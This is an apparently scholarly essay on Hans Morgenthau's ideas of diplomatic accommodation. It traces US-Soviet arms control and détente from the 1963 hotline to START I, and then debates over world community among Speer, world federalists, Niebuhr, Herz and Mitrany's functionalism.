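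The debate grew much livelier in 2025, when President Trump tried to settle Russia's war in Ukraine by dealing directly with Moscow. In *Foreign Affairs* that March, Monica Duffy Toft asked whether the talks might become a new Yalta. Stacie Goddard argued in the same magazine that Trump had given up competing with the other great powers and preferred to collude with them, much as the European monarchies did after 1815. She noted that their arrangement eventually broke down. That December, Trump's National Security Strategy announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century American warning to European powers to stay out of the western hemisphere. A month later, American forces seized the president of Venezuela in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial.

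These moves had little in common with what Morgenthau had proposed. He wanted both powers to withdraw from positions near each other and to show restraint in the countries between them. A government that claims its own neighbourhood but concedes nothing elsewhere has announced a sphere of influence that its rivals haven't accepted. Ukraine also shows how hard his "immense task" has become. It lies between two alliances, and its people have fought for years to avoid absorption by Russia. They would have to live with any buffer that outsiders designed.

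## Negotiated limits and détente, 1963 to 1991

Morgenthau wanted the great powers to settle their territorial quarrels before they tried to reduce their weapons. "Men do not fight because they have arms," he wrote in *Politics Among Nations*, arguing that they have arms because they think they may need to fight. According to SuperSummary, by disarmament he meant reducing or eliminating weapons to end an arms race. He expected any race to start again if the conflict behind it remained.

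His argument depends on the ratio between the two forces. Governments that limit their armies must decide how many soldiers each may keep, and no government can say how many it needs without considering what it may have to fight about. At the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in 1932, Germany demanded equality with France, but the French wanted to stay stronger because they expected the Germans to use equality to overturn the peace treaty of 1919. No method of counting divisions could satisfy both, because whoever won the dispute over numbers would probably also get their way on the treaty.

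Morgenthau contrasted this failure with the Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817, in which Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes. He thought the agreement had lasted because neither country seriously meant to fight the other there. But the two countries quarrelled over the Canadian border until the 1840s and settled much of it only after they had limited their ships.

Morgenthau did allow for narrower agreements. In a lecture before the 1963 test ban, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Morgenthau Connects Disarmament With Solution of Political Conflicts*, he called disarmament conferences "a kind of ritual" that did not address the underlying conflicts. But he thought the two sides might limit their arsenals if each had nuclear forces that the other could not destroy. He also saw the Geneva talks on nuclear testing as a sign that they could reach limited technical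 agreements. By 1969 he had exempted nuclear weapons from his rule altogether.

His critics thought he had reversed cause and effect. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* argued that disarmament was a new kind of problem, to which the realists' accumulated lore was irrelevant. Weapons can create a conflict as well as reflect one, as the Soviet missiles in Cuba had done. If they often do, governments might ease a quarrel by limiting weapons first.

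These are the main limits that Washington and Moscow negotiated:

| Agreement | Main terms | Political settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A teletype link between the two capitals | None |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Tacit and partial, over Germany and Berlin |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | Five countries may have nuclear weapons; other members renounce them and accept inspection | Before, on German access to nuclear weapons |
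| ABM Treaty, May 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site; one site each from 1974 | Before in Europe, none elsewhere |
| SALT I interim agreement, May 1972 | Five-year freeze on missile launchers. United States: 1,054 on land, up to 710 at sea. Soviet Union: 1,618 on land, up to 950 at sea | Before in Europe, none elsewhere |
| SALT II, June 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Before in Europe, none in Africa or Asia |
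| INF Treaty, December 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Before on Europe's frontiers; after on Afghanistan and German unity |
| Conventional Forces in Europe, November 1990 | 20,000 tanks and 20,000 artillery pieces for each alliance | Before |
| START I, July 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Before |

### From the hotline to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

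The hotline helped both governments whatever they disagreed about, so they could set it up without settling their disputes. During the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev's first letter had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and Dobrynin had sent his cables through Western Union, whose messenger came to the embassy on a bicycle. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft had taken off in the Mediterranean to help an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked.

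The test ban took longer. Foreign instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere but couldn't always distinguish a small underground one from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and Khrushchev was offering three. That July, negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in less than two weeks.

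If Trachtenberg is right about the tacit bargain over Germany, a political settlement came with the treaty. Moscow had insisted for five years on banning all tests or none. The New York Review of Books attributed its change of mind instead to the strain of paying for defence, space flight, foreign aid and consumer goods. That strain may explain why Khrushchev wanted better relations, but it hardly explains why he chose this treaty, since testing underground was expensive too. Both countries later exploded more bombs underground than they ever had above ground. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout without slowing the arms race, which is about what Morgenthau would have expected from a technical agreement.

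The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits his order better. Moscow would not sign while NATO was still considering its shared missile fleet, and the talks made real progress only after Johnson dropped the plan. The two superpowers then had a common interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. In return for those countries' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race. They set no deadline, and the countries without nuclear weapons have complained about its absence ever since.

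### Germany's frontiers and the Berlin agreement

Willy Brandt, who became West German chancellor in October 1969, did much of what Morgenthau had been asking for. In a treaty with Moscow in August 1970, his government accepted Europe's existing frontiers as inviolable, including Poland's western border and the line between the two Germanies. A treaty with Poland followed in December. West Germany also gave the Soviet government a letter saying that the Moscow treaty left it free to seek German unity peacefully.

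Berlin linked the negotiations. Brandt said that his parliament would not ratify the treaties until the four occupying powers had made West Berlin safer. Moscow replied that it would not put a Berlin agreement into force until Bonn had ratified them. NATO refused to attend the European security conference the Soviet government wanted until there was a deal on Berlin. Morgenthau had criticised diplomats for splitting a conflict into separate incidents, but here each government made agreement on one part of the quarrel conditional on agreement on another.

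The four powers signed the Berlin agreement in September 1971. The Soviet Union promised that civilian traffic to West Berlin would move without obstruction. The Western powers agreed that West Berlin was not part of West Germany, though the two could develop their ties. The negotiators never agreed on whether they were discussing all of Berlin, as the Western governments held, or only the western half, as the Soviet government held, so the text refers to "the relevant area". The negotiators had followed Morgenthau's 1960 advice to discuss practical arrangements and leave the legal rights alone.

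The settlement nearly failed in Bonn. In April 1972 the opposition came within two votes of removing Brandt, and East German intelligence had bribed at least one of the deputies who saved him. The parliament ratified the treaties on 17 May, with most of the opposition abstaining. The two Germanies signed a treaty with each other in December and joined the United Nations the following year. The powers had twice come close to war over Berlin, but they had no comparable crisis there again.

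In *Nixon and the World* (The New Republic, January 1973), Morgenthau credited Brandt with the "pacification of Central Europe" and gave President Nixon none of the credit. This was unfair to Nixon on the Berlin agreement, which Henry Kissinger helped to negotiate in secret, partly through private talks with Dobrynin, although he had at first distrusted Brandt's policy.

### SALT and the Kissinger-Dobrynin channel

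President Johnson had planned to announce the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) on 21 August 1968, but he cancelled after Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia the night before, which delayed the talks. Morgenthau later called the cancellation one of the two most fateful American mistakes since 1945, because it punished the United States along with the Soviet Union. This judgement was consistent with his other views, since Czechoslovakia lay inside the Soviet sphere and he no longer believed that limits on nuclear weapons had to wait for a political settlement.

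The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and soon stalled. The Soviet delegation wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, whereas the Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles as well. A country that could stop most of its rival's missiles might risk striking first and relying on its defences against whatever survived, so the rival would build more missiles to get through. If both countries gave up most of their defences, they would stay vulnerable and have less reason to add to their arsenals.

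Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock in private. In May 1971 their governments announced that they would negotiate a treaty on defences and some limits on offensive weapons. Gerard Smith, who led the official American delegation, learned of this only shortly before the public did. As Morgenthau would have predicted, private talks succeeded where formal ones had failed, but they kept out people who might have caught mistakes. Kissinger had told Dobrynin that the agreement could include submarine missiles or leave them out. He then spent months getting them back into the agreement, and the Soviet Union got a generous allowance.

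Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Less than three weeks earlier Nixon had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and some of his advisers had expected Brezhnev to cancel the summit. Brezhnev went ahead because he decided that agreements on arms and Germany mattered more. When they signed, the two governments had a settlement in central Europe but none in Vietnam or the Middle East.

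SALT I counted launchers, not warheads, so a missile counted as one however many warheads it carried. The United States had begun to fit missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that could each hit a different target. The Minuteman III carried three and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually about ten. Nixon's decision to test and deploy MIRVs was the other mistake that Morgenthau called "most fateful". He argued in The New Republic that one side could check the number of missiles from outside the other's territory, but not the number of warheads inside them, so MIRVs were "probably" an insuperable obstacle to the next treaty.

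He was right about the arms race. The American stock of strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973. But he was too pessimistic about counting, because the negotiators of SALT II agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them.

Deterrence explains the ABM Treaty about as well as accommodation does. Neither government had a missile defence that worked, and both could see that trying to build one would be ruinously expensive. Nixon's programme had survived in the Senate in 1969 only because the vice-president cast the deciding vote. The two governments might have signed the same treaty out of mutual fear and a shortage of money alone. Fear alone, however, had not settled the status of Berlin in 1961.

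### The Basic Principles of 1972

Three days after SALT I, Nixon and Brezhnev signed twelve Basic Principles of Relations. They promised to avoid military confrontations and to prevent situations that could dangerously worsen relations. In the second principle, they agreed that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense, directly or indirectly, were inconsistent with these aims. They also agreed on the need to recognise each other's security interests on the basis of equality.

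Americans tended to remember the sentence about unilateral advantage, which they took as a Soviet promise not to exploit trouble in poorer countries. Soviet leaders valued the sentence about equality, because the United States had at last accepted their country as a power with worldwide interests. The document also used their term "peaceful coexistence", which in Soviet doctrine meant that the great powers should not fight each other but that communists would go on supporting revolutions. Brezhnev told his party's congress in February 1976 that détente could not abolish the laws of the class struggle.

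The American government did not expect the rivalry to stop either. Department of State (1974) published Kissinger's statement to the Senate on détente under a title that paired "the reality of competition" with "the imperative of cooperation". But the Basic Principles did not specify which kinds of competition were acceptable. Under Morgenthau's rules, the two governments would have compared their vital interests and bargained over particular places. Instead they signed a general promise without settling their disputes in the regions where they were still competing. The Berlin agreement was also ambiguous, but it included practical rules for how border guards should handle lorries, while the Basic Principles included nothing comparable for Angola.

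### Helsinki, 1975

Thirty-five governments signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, ending the security conference that Moscow had wanted. The signatories were the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. The Final Act, a political commitment rather than a treaty, declared Europe's frontiers inviolable but allowed changes made peacefully and by agreement. The signatories also promised to respect human rights, to make it easier for divided families to meet, and to give notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops.

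Here the settlement clearly came first, because Brandt's treaties had already dealt with the frontiers and Helsinki publicly confirmed them. Brezhnev regarded this as a triumph. Many Americans agreed and accused President Gerald Ford of giving eastern Europe away, much as critics had accused Roosevelt after Yalta.

The clauses on human rights mattered more than either side expected. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, so dissidents could quote their own government's promise. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77. Most of Orlov's group were soon in prison or abroad. But follow-up conferences kept the subject on the agenda, and Western governments could now raise it without proposing to change any borders.

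After the first quarrels, the Virginia Quarterly Review reported that trade and travel between eastern and western Europe kept expanding even while governments argued over arms and human rights. West Berliners could visit relatives in the East, and few Europeans on either side wanted to give up this trade and travel. This helps explain why détente lasted longer in Europe than between Washington and Moscow.

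### How détente failed

The first serious test came on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and had flown their diplomats' families home, but they did not warn Washington. Both superpowers then sent arms to their allies. After a ceasefire on 22 October, Israeli troops surrounded an Egyptian army. On the 24th, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon proposing that the two superpowers send troops together to enforce the truce, and said he would have to consider acting alone if Nixon refused.

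Kissinger and other officials met that night without Nixon, who was preoccupied with the Watergate scandal, and put American forces around the world on a higher state of alert. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's discussions, later wrote that its members found the alert baffling and decided not to respond. Kissinger pressed the Israelis to let supplies through to the trapped army, and the United Nations sent a force without American or Soviet soldiers.

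Each government could accuse the other of seeking unilateral advantage. The Soviet Union had kept quiet about the attack, and Kissinger spent the following months negotiating between Egypt and Israel in a way that pushed the Soviet Union out of the region's diplomacy. Fear of nuclear war may have kept both from going further, but détente also helped, because the two leaders could write to each other within hours.

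Segal (1974), in *The end of détente*, judged the policy to be "in total ruin" by July 1974. This was premature, since Ford and Brezhnev agreed that November on equal limits for a second SALT treaty, and the Helsinki conference was still to come. But American support for détente was already weakening.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, wanted to make normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on its letting more Jews emigrate. In memoirs excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* (1982), Kissinger, who was defending his own record, complained that Jackson kept raising his demands, at one point to 100,000 exit permits a year. Congress passed Jackson's amendment, and in January 1975 Moscow rejected the trade agreement. Emigration that year was less than 40 per cent of the 1973 figure. It rose again to about 50,000 in 1979, when Moscow hoped for a new arms treaty. Soviet leaders were using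 exit permits to bargain, and Jackson had asked for more than they would grant.

According to Time, Kissinger's conservative critics disliked signing agreements with a declared adversary, while his liberal critics had long wanted such agreements but distrusted anything from Nixon. Kissinger thought this coalition had taken away the rewards he could offer Moscow without giving him stronger threats. Morgenthau had warned that diplomats must win the public over gradually, and Kissinger's secrecy had left few people outside the government who could defend détente.

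The war in Angola further damaged détente. Portugal was due to give up the colony in November 1975, and three movements fought over it. The Soviet Union armed one, while the United States and South Africa supported the other two, with covert American money from July and South African troops from October. In November Fidel Castro sent Cuban soldiers to save the Soviet-backed side, apparently without asking Moscow first. The Senate voted in December to cut off American aid, and by the next spring more than 30,000 Cuban soldiers were in Angola. Ford, who faced a challenge from the right in the presidential primaries, stopped using the word "détente".

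By Morgenthau's standards, neither superpower had a vital interest in Angola. Its loss did little harm to American security, and an American company went on pumping oil there under the protection of Cuban troops. But many Americans saw the loss as proof that Brezhnev had broken his word. Soviet officials thought they were helping a liberation movement against South Africa, and they had never promised not to help such movements.

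The same argument continued under President Jimmy Carter. In June 1978, after Soviet and Cuban forces had intervened in Ethiopia, he said that détente required "similar restraints on both sides" and that the Soviet Union could choose confrontation or cooperation. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente*, *Pravda* replied four days later that the speech smelled of the Cold War. The newspaper complained that Carter wanted to criticise the Soviet system at home while forbidding Moscow to support liberation movements abroad.

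Carter and Brezhnev still signed SALT II in June 1979. It allowed each side 1,200 ballistic missiles with multiple warheads. Time reported that Kissinger put this at 200 more than Brezhnev had once offered him. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December. They killed its communist president, Hafizullah Amin, whom Moscow suspected of turning towards the Americans, and installed another. Soviet leaders were trying to hold on to a collapsing communist neighbour, but Carter saw a possible threat to Persian Gulf oil. He asked the Senate to set the treaty aside, but both governments kept roughly to its limits until 1986.

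### Morgenthau's judgement

Morgenthau welcomed détente at first. In his 1972 preface to the fifth edition of *Politics Among Nations*, he suggested that the superpowers had for practical purposes ended the Cold War by accepting the division of Europe. But Lebow notes that the book's chapter on the balance of power kept the pessimism of earlier editions.

In January 1973 Morgenthau praised Nixon for "general and complete ideological disarmament", saying the president had dropped the crusading spirit and dealt with communist governments in a businesslike way. He also thought the opening to China had made Moscow more willing to compromise, because it feared its two main enemies would join forces. But he worried that Americans who had once thought only about ideology would now conclude that nothing important divided them from the communist powers. In his view foreign policy still had to reconcile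 hostile interests, which friendly summits did not do by themselves.

He also saw that the superpowers had no agreement on what made a government legitimate, as the monarchs who managed Europe after 1815 had. He wrote in The New Republic that the superpowers were restrained because they could not impose their will on most smaller countries and because a war between them would destroy both. *Politics Among Nations* had said much the same about fear in 1948. It's hard to tell from his account how much diplomacy had added to this restraint.

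By 1976 Morgenthau thought the word "détente" meant nothing unless one examined what had happened to each point of tension. That is a fair test, and the results are uneven. Berlin and Germany's frontiers had largely stopped being dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union were adding launchers more slowly but warheads faster. In Africa and the Middle East they had managed some crises but settled almost nothing. Morgenthau died in July 1980, seven months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

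### The INF Treaty and the end of the Cold War

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any city in western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this kind. Moscow refused. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

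Four years later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed almost exactly what Reagan had proposed. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other cut up or blow up its missiles, and for thirteen years each country could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons, so it is a better test of Morgenthau's claim than SALT, which had only limited the growth of nuclear arsenals.

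The terms support those who credit Western pressure, since Gorbachev would have had much less reason to give up the SS-20s without American missiles in Europe. He also worried about how quickly the new Pershing missiles could strike. But the same pressure had produced a walkout in 1983 and, that autumn, real fear in Moscow of an American attack. Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence did not force the final concession either. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev made any deal depend on limits to that plan, and Reagan refused. Gorbachev dropped the condition the following February, after Soviet scientists had argued that their country could counter such a defence cheaply.

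Soviet decline explains why Gorbachev wanted relief. The economy had almost stopped growing, military spending took a far larger share of output than in the United States, and the price of oil, the main Soviet export, roughly halved in 1986. But the INF missiles already existed, and destroying them saved little. Gorbachev's predecessors had faced most of the same problems and responded by spending more on weapons. Decline can even make a government more aggressive, as it did in Austria-Hungary in 1914.

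The inspections are easier to explain by a change in Soviet ideas. Soviet governments since Stalin had treated foreign inspectors as spies. Morgenthau had also thought effective inspection a hopeless demand, telling his Harvard audience that to want it was "to desire a utopia or not to want disarmament", according to The Harvard Crimson. Gorbachev and his advisers held that a country could not make itself safe by frightening its rival, which was close to what Morgenthau had said about nuclear weapons. A leader who believed this could accept inspectors and uneven cuts because he cared less about who was ahead. These ideas probably appealed to Soviet officials partly because the old policy was failing, so nobody can separate the two causes completely.

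Accommodation contributed in less visible ways. In September 1986, at a Stockholm conference that grew out of the Helsinki process, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military manoeuvres on its own soil for the first time, a year before it accepted missile inspections. West Germany had recognised the frontiers and renounced nuclear weapons, so Gorbachev had less to fear from it than Khrushchev had. Reagan went from denouncing the Soviet Union to bargaining with it, and agreed with Gorbachev in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Yet Nixon and Kissinger, who had negotiated détente, warned publicly in April 1987 against removing the missiles while the Soviet army remained so much larger than NATO's.

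The INF Treaty came before most of the political settlement. Gorbachev agreed in April 1988 to leave Afghanistan and announced that December that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men. He let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall in 1989 and accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990. The strict version of Morgenthau's claim therefore fails here, unless the frontier treaties of the 1970s count as a sufficient settlement. The INF Treaty eased the conflict by showing each side that the other would carry out what it had signed. This supports the critics who thought that limits on weapons could come before a political settlement.

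Talks on conventional forces followed his sequence much more closely. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had negotiated over troops in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without agreeing even on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had there. New talks opened in March 1989, and the delegates finished a treaty in twenty months, as communist rule collapsed in eastern Europe. By then Germany had accepted a limit of 370,000 troops, and the Soviet Union had agreed to bring its army home. START I, signed in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, required the first large cuts in long-range nuclear weapons.

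Deterrence explains why the superpowers never fought each other. It may also help explain why Gorbachev could let eastern Europe go, since no one was likely to invade a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. But it doesn't explain why he chose to, because Soviet leaders also had plenty of warheads in 1968, when they sent tanks to Prague.

Morgenthau had expected peace to come from the two powers respecting each other's spheres of influence, but the Cold War in Europe ended when Gorbachev gave up the Soviet sphere. The border between Germany and Poland outlasted that sphere, and in November 1990 the united Germany signed a treaty confirming the line Brandt had accepted twenty years earlier.

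## Whether accommodation leads to a world community

By 1991 American and Soviet diplomats had done much of what Morgenthau asked. They had settled Europe's frontiers and begun to cut their countries' arsenals. Morgenthau's programme treated this as only preparation for a world community. He gave diplomats nine rules but wrote very little about how people in different countries would come to share loyalties.

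### Four ways to read the claim

Suppose Upland and Lowland divide the river as agreed and send their soldiers home. Morgenthau's claim about what follows could mean any of four things:

| Accommodation | What happens in the river valley | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes community | Each bargain makes the two peoples feel more like one society | Decades of successful bargains without any growth in common loyalties |
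| Permits community | With the soldiers gone, traders, students and married couples can cross the border and form common loyalties themselves | Common loyalties that grew while the armies still faced each other |
| Buys time for community | The treaty prevents a war this summer and perhaps the next | A war that the treaty failed to prevent |
| Keeps community alive as an ideal | Leaders never expect a common government but ask what its judges would think fair | Leaders who bargain from strength and never consider fairness |

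Most of Morgenthau's wording suggests that accommodation makes a world community possible. He called it a method of "establishing the preconditions for permanent peace". Speer summarised the argument similarly, writing that a sense of world community "cannot form unless" statesmen first ease the tensions between nations. On this reading, accommodation is necessary for a world community but does not create one by itself.

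On the last page of *Politics Among Nations*, though, Morgenthau wrote of "the peace-preserving and community-building processes of diplomacy", which sounds like a claim that diplomacy helps cause a community to form. He didn't explain how. The likeliest explanation comes from his account of peace inside a country, where people who are opponents on one issue are allies on another. When two governments settle a quarrel, the interests their peoples already share matter more relative to those that divide them. This gives diplomacy a small causal role, but only if shared interests already exist.

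The view that accommodation was meant to buy time fits Morgenthau's fear of nuclear war, especially from the late 1950s. But a statesman who wanted only time could settle for a well-armed truce, and Morgenthau asked for more. The view that world community was an ideal for him also has some support. Lebow argues that Morgenthau's most important aim as a theorist after 1945 was to persuade statesmen to accept some form of authority above the state. But Morgenthau had come to think that people would need such an authority to survive, so he saw it as more than a standard for judging policy.

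### Speer's objection

James Speer, who taught at a college in Denver, thought the whole programme was confused. His objection can be set out in five steps:

1. States act from a lust for power, and nothing above them restrains it.

2. States of this kind keep an agreement only while the balance of power makes it worth their while.

3. A world community would require them to accept common standards even when these cost them power.

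4. Diplomats rearrange interests. They can't give anyone new motives.

5. Patient diplomacy therefore can't turn the rivalry of states into a moral union.

Speer called Morgenthau's starting point "super-Hobbesian" and his remedy "Lockean". Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government live in constant danger of war and escape it only by submitting to a ruler who can frighten them all. John Locke thought that people had moral duties to one another before they had a government, and that they set one up by consent to protect their rights. Speer objected that Morgenthau described a world like Hobbes's and then expected statesmen to escape it in the way Locke described.

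Morgenthau gave Speer good grounds for the opening premise. In 1946 he wrote that a desire to dominate is present in all political action. But Rösch (2013), in *The Human Condition of Politics*, argues that this was only one of two ideas of power in Morgenthau's work. His early German and French writings also contained a normative concept, in which people gain power when they pursue their interests together through dialogue, and so learn what they are capable of. Rösch thinks Morgenthau failed to keep the two apart once he was writing in English. If so, Speer was attacking a position that Morgenthau's American readers could reasonably have found in his books, though it left out his normative concept of power.

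The claim about agreements is too broad. According to E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law*, Morgenthau thought states obey most international law without compulsion because it suits them. Enforcement becomes a serious problem only when a rule affects the parties' relative power. Those rules matter most for preventing war, so Speer's premise holds in the cases most important to his argument.

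His third premise is the easiest to answer. A community doesn't require its members to stop wanting power. The citizens of Chicago wanted it as much as anyone, and they lived in peace with the citizens of Milwaukee. Lebow describes Morgenthau's view that people who can't satisfy their own ambitions transfer them to the nation, where selfishness passes for patriotism. The ambition is permanent, but it can attach to something other than the nation, as it did when Europeans gave their strongest loyalties to a church or a dynasty. In his chapter on the principles of realism, Morgenthau said that larger units might well replace nation-states, provided that statesmen brought this about through the "workmanlike manipulation of the perennial forces" of politics. He was asking for people to attach their ambition to something new, which is a smaller change than the one Speer had in mind.

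This shows that Morgenthau doesn't contradict himself, but it doesn't explain how to transfer loyalties, and Speer's fourth premise still stands on that point. An ambassador can give up a missile base in exchange for a promise, but has nothing to offer that would make a Russian farmer care about farmers in Iowa.

Speer also tried to trace Morgenthau's supposed confusion to his education. He suspected that German romantic nationalism, which held that a people grows like an organism and can't be assembled by lawyers, had influenced Morgenthau. He thought Germany's unhappy experience of loose confederations might have prejudiced him against federal government. Speer conceded that Morgenthau had not cited the romantic nationalists. Even if Speer's guess is right, it has no bearing on whether a world community must come before a world government.

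### The federalists' answer

Speer sympathised with the world federalists, who thought Morgenthau had the order backwards and that a common government creates a community. The federalists were a considerable movement in the 1940s. The American Senate had approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945, with the peace groups united behind it. The United States bombed Hiroshima nine days later, and Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, described how the bomb revived the old arguments about world organisation in a sharper form and left the groups that had settled for the United Nations confused and dismayed. At Morgenthau's own university, the chancellor, Robert Hutchins, chaired a committee that published a draft constitution for the world in 1948. The American lawyers whom Morgenthau had criticised in 1946 wanted to turn the United Nations into "a general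 government".

Their best argument was that a world government could govern individuals rather than states. Under the first American constitution, Congress asked the thirteen states for money and often did not get it, and it could hardly have sent an army to collect. The constitution of 1787 let the federal government tax and prosecute individuals. Speer cited James Madison on this difference and thought Morgenthau was weak on federal theory because he missed it. A world government of this type could arrest an engineer building an illegal bomb without making war on the engineer's country.

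History also gives the federalists some support, because the French state existed for centuries before it had a national community. In the 1860s many people in the French countryside spoke little or no French and had only a vague idea of belonging to France. Over the next fifty years the state built roads and railways and required children to attend school and young men to serve in the army, and most rural people came to think of themselves as French.

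Yugoslavia's peoples shared schools, an army and a government for most of the years between 1918 and 1991, then fought one another as the country broke up. A common government seems to help a community grow when people already find that government tolerable. French kings united France largely through war and marriage, methods that nobody could recommend for uniting nuclear powers. The federalists could show what a world government might do once it existed, but they still had to persuade Stalin to join one. A world police force trying to stop an engineer with a bomb would first have to get past the army guarding the laboratory.

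Speer pointed to opinion polls as evidence that people were readier for world government than Morgenthau supposed. Depending on the question, between a large minority and a substantial majority of those asked in Western countries favoured one strong enough to keep the peace. But people can say yes to a pollster without committing themselves to anything. Under Mill's test, which Morgenthau had borrowed, they must also be willing to do what a government requires of them, and few of the polls mentioned taxes or immigration.

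### Niebuhr and Herz

The Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1942) divided the planners of the postwar world into idealists, who wanted a single global government, and realists, who doubted that anyone could create one. He was closer to the realists, but he took the idealists' goal more seriously than most realists did. Sabella explains in *The Peril and Promise of World Community* that Niebuhr thought two forces made the attempt to build a global community all but inevitable. Technology had made nations depend on one another, and the great religions and philosophies shared the belief that moral duties extend beyond national borders.

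In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), Niebuhr called the world community "mankind's final possibility and impossibility". He thought that people had to work for it even though they would never complete it, and that they could bear this only if they believed God would finish what they could not.

Niebuhr was blunter in *Foreign Affairs* in 1949. Governments, he argued, cannot be created by decree and have only a limited power to unite a community. He compared the police to an arm of the community's body, and wrote that "if the body is in pieces, the arm cannot integrate it". He also denied that mutual fear would create a world community. Peoples had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had formed a community because they were afraid of each other. If he was right, the route that Campbell Craig finds in Morgenthau's later writing, from nuclear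 fear to a world state, has no precedent. By the mid-1950s Niebuhr was arguing for coexistence with the Soviet Union, as a long and uncomfortable wait during which habits of mutual trust might grow, though he did not say who would cultivate them.

John Herz, a German-Jewish refugee like Morgenthau, came closest to describing a mechanism. In 1950 he described what he called the security dilemma, in which a government arms itself because it fears its neighbours. The neighbours can't be sure that the weapons are for defence, so they arm too, and everyone ends up more frightened than before. This can happen even if no one lusts for power. Herz's account answers Speer better than anything in *Politics Among Nations*, because diplomats can reduce fear by arranging exchanges of information and troop withdrawals, even if they can do nothing about ambition.

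In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), Herz proposed mutual accommodation as a "holding operation". The two blocs would mark out their spheres, leave each other alone inside them and limit their weapons. He hoped people would use the time this gained to learn what he called universalism, and begin to treat the survival of humanity as an interest of their own. Herz reasoned that missiles had left the territorial state unable to protect its citizens, so their loyalty to it should weaken. In a 1968 essay, he admitted that nationalism was still strong and that the territorial state would probably last much longer than he had predicted.

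Of the three men, Herz most clearly treated accommodation as a way to gain time. Niebuhr combined this view with an ideal he never expected anyone to reach. Morgenthau claimed more for diplomacy than the other two did, but said less about what would come after it.

### Mitrany's missing link

The Romanian-born scholar David Mitrany proposed a way to use the time that accommodation provides. In his 1943 London pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*, he argued that governments should stop trying to keep nations "peacefully apart" and instead bring them together in practical work. This approach is known as functionalism.

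In the river valley, Upland and Lowland would hand the dam to a joint commission of engineers. Neither government would give up its sovereignty or sign a constitution, and the commission would have authority only over the water. Farmers in both countries would come to rely on it in a drought, and after some years it might make sense to add a common electricity grid, and then an agency to run the railway. People would start to look to these bodies for services their own governments used to provide or had never provided, and Mitrany expected their loyalties to follow. He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency that had built dams across seven states since 1933 without redrawing any state borders.

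Morgenthau had already doubted these functionalist ideas in 1948. He thought that the benefits a citizen receives from international agencies are small and out of sight, whereas the nation offers protection, work and pride, and that any serious conflict between governments would outweigh the agencies' good work. International law gave him another reason for doubt. If states cooperate easily only where their relative power isn't at stake, they can keep adding postal unions and weather bureaus without affecting the causes of war. Speer thought the findings of Ernst Haas's study of the International Labour Organisation, *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), tended to confirm that functionalism held little promise as a path to peace.

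Morgenthau nevertheless wrote the introduction when an American publisher reissued Mitrany's pamphlet in 1966. By then he thought nuclear weapons had made the nation-state obsolete, and he wrote that the future of the civilised world was "intimately tied to the future of the functional approach". Scheuerman complains that Morgenthau insisted on a world state while decrying even modest attempts at global governance, but the introduction is an exception. In it, Morgenthau also comes close to admitting that diplomacy alone would not produce a community, since he would hardly have needed Mitrany if it did.

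### Coal, steel and American soldiers

Functionalism had its best trial in Western Europe. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority, which he said would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Armies depended on steel, so the plan went well beyond cooperation on services such as the post. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952. Its High Authority could tax and fine companies directly, so it drew on federalist ideas as well as Mitrany's.

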